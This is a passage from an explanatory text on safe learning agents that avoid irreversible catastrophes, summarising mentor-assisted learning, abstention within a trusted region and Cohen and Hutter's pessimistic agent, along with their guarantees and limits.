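Most theoretical work avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, for example because someone resets it. Some definitions of success also avoid it, by comparing the agent only with the best it could do from its present state. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because every action there is equally bad. Other work gives the agent prior knowledge, such as a list of dangerous actions or a policy known to be safe. A third approach lets the agent ask someone for help.

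### Learning from a mentor

Even access to a mentor is not always enough to avoid catastrophe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent whose score at each step is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. Its overall chance is the product of these scores, so small risks add up. An agent with a 99.9% chance of safety at each step has only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand steps.

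"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, the agent can make both its extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking approach zero as the number of steps grows.

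The result also depends on an assumption they call local generalisation. Suppose the agent is in state s and copies what the mentor did in an earlier state s′. The chance of avoiding catastrophe may then differ from what the mentor's own choice in s would give by at most

L × (distance between s and s′)

where L is a constant. If L is 1 and the states are 0.02 apart, copying the mentor adds at most two percentage points of risk.

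The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward, in environments where some actions are irreversible. At each step, their agent works as follows:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do.
2. The agent finds the most similar state in which it asked for help as unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is further away than a threshold, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor shows it.
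4. Otherwise, it follows the prediction. It still asks occasionally at random, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

The agent never sees a reward and learns only from the mentor's choices. This suits a deployed agent that no longer receives rewards, and it avoids the need to extrapolate them. However, the theorem compares the agent only with its mentor, so it does not guarantee better results than the mentor would achieve.

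Over T steps, the number of requests for help and the total reward lost both grow roughly in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Dividing by T gives the rate per step. The table ignores constant and logarithmic factors.

| Dimensions | Rate after a million steps | Steps until the rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
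| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

With ten dimensions, the agent would become self-sufficient far too slowly to be useful. The researchers say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded data could improve the bounds considerably.

The algorithm also has to measure distances between states perfectly, which the CoinRun results suggest is optimistic. If an agent's features ignore the coin, two levels that differ only in where the coin lies will seem identical, and the agent will not ask for help. The measure must also reflect what matters to the outcome. The researchers give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one measuring 3 mm and the other 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer rose sharply above 3 mm, the measure would have to treat these spots as quite different.

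### Falling back without a mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) replace the mentor with a safe fallback. The agent already has a policy that works well in familiar situations. In each new situation, it can commit to that policy or abstain. If it abstains, it always earns 0 and learns nothing. If it commits, it earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and it then sees a noisy version of the reward.

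They represent the most familiar situation as a point and measure novelty as the distance from it. The reward for committing is positive at that point and can change by at most L for each unit of distance. At distance d, the reward therefore can't fall below −L × d, however badly the agent's policy generalises.

The agent uses this bound to decide where to experiment. If it expects to face T situations, it draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the familiar point and abstains everywhere outside. The radius is about 6.9 for a thousand situations and 13.8 for a million. With L at 1, one mistake in the larger region loses at most about 14 in reward, which is little compared with what the agent could gain over a million situations. The radius is larger for longer planned runs because the agent has more time to make up for a mistake, but it stays fixed during the run.

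Inside the trusted region, the agent divides situations into small bins. It commits in each bin until it can conclude with high confidence, from the rewards it has seen there, that committing is harmful. From then on it abstains in that bin. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average regret per situation approaches zero as T grows. The share of situations outside the trusted region also approaches zero, so abstaining there adds less and less to the average regret.

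Liaw and Plaut also prove that an agent needs caution but that caution can't always succeed. Suppose every situation lies at distance T, and committing might earn either 1 everywhere or 1 − LT. An agent that commits even once could lose LT − 1, and one that never commits could miss a total reward of T. One of these losses is always possible, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret will approach zero.

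Their agent needs to see rewards, and a train-and-deploy agent doesn't see them. Without rewards, their agent could never find out which bins were harmful. It could still commit safely anywhere less than r₀/L from a familiar point with reward r₀, because the reward within that distance must be positive. If r₀ is 0.5 and L is 1, the distance is 0.5. This is another form of cautious planning, since the agent acts only where acting is better under the worst reward function consistent with its knowledge.

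The agent must also know L, and the reward must not drop suddenly. A drop like the one in Bastani and colleagues' dose example would require a very large L, which would make the guarantee much weaker. It may also be hard to find a fallback that is safe everywhere, since even stopping can be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) combines cautious planning with asking for help. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world, each of which predicts observations and rewards. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β, and then follows the policy with the best worst-case expected reward across them.

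This rule leaves out the least probable models, however bad the outcomes they predict. Suppose the delivery robot gives its fifth model a probability of 18% and the other four 20.5% each. With β at 0.8, the other four are enough, and the robot crosses the black floor. With β at 0.9, it has to include the fifth, so it goes around.

Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so it has to get that experience from the mentor. To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It asks if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For the delivery robot, the worst-case value is 4. If it drew the first reward model and a mentor who would take route A, the mentor would earn 10, so the robot would ask if the margin were less than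 6. Because the agent judges the mentor by a random draw instead of the worst case, it avoids the problem of the robot that would never ask for advice.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and may do better, while its probability of asking for help approaches zero. They also prove that for any event in a broad class that has never happened before, designers can set β high enough that the agent will very probably never cause it unless the mentor has already done so. The designers don't have to describe the event, so the guarantee can cover disasters that nobody thought of.

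The guarantee doesn't distinguish between good and bad events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would also leave it to its mentor to cause beneficial events for the first time. The models the agent considers must include the true world, and the agent must keep receiving observations and rewards, unlike an agent in the train-and-deploy setting. The calculations are also intractable in general. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an idealised solution and hope that practical approximations will keep some of its properties.
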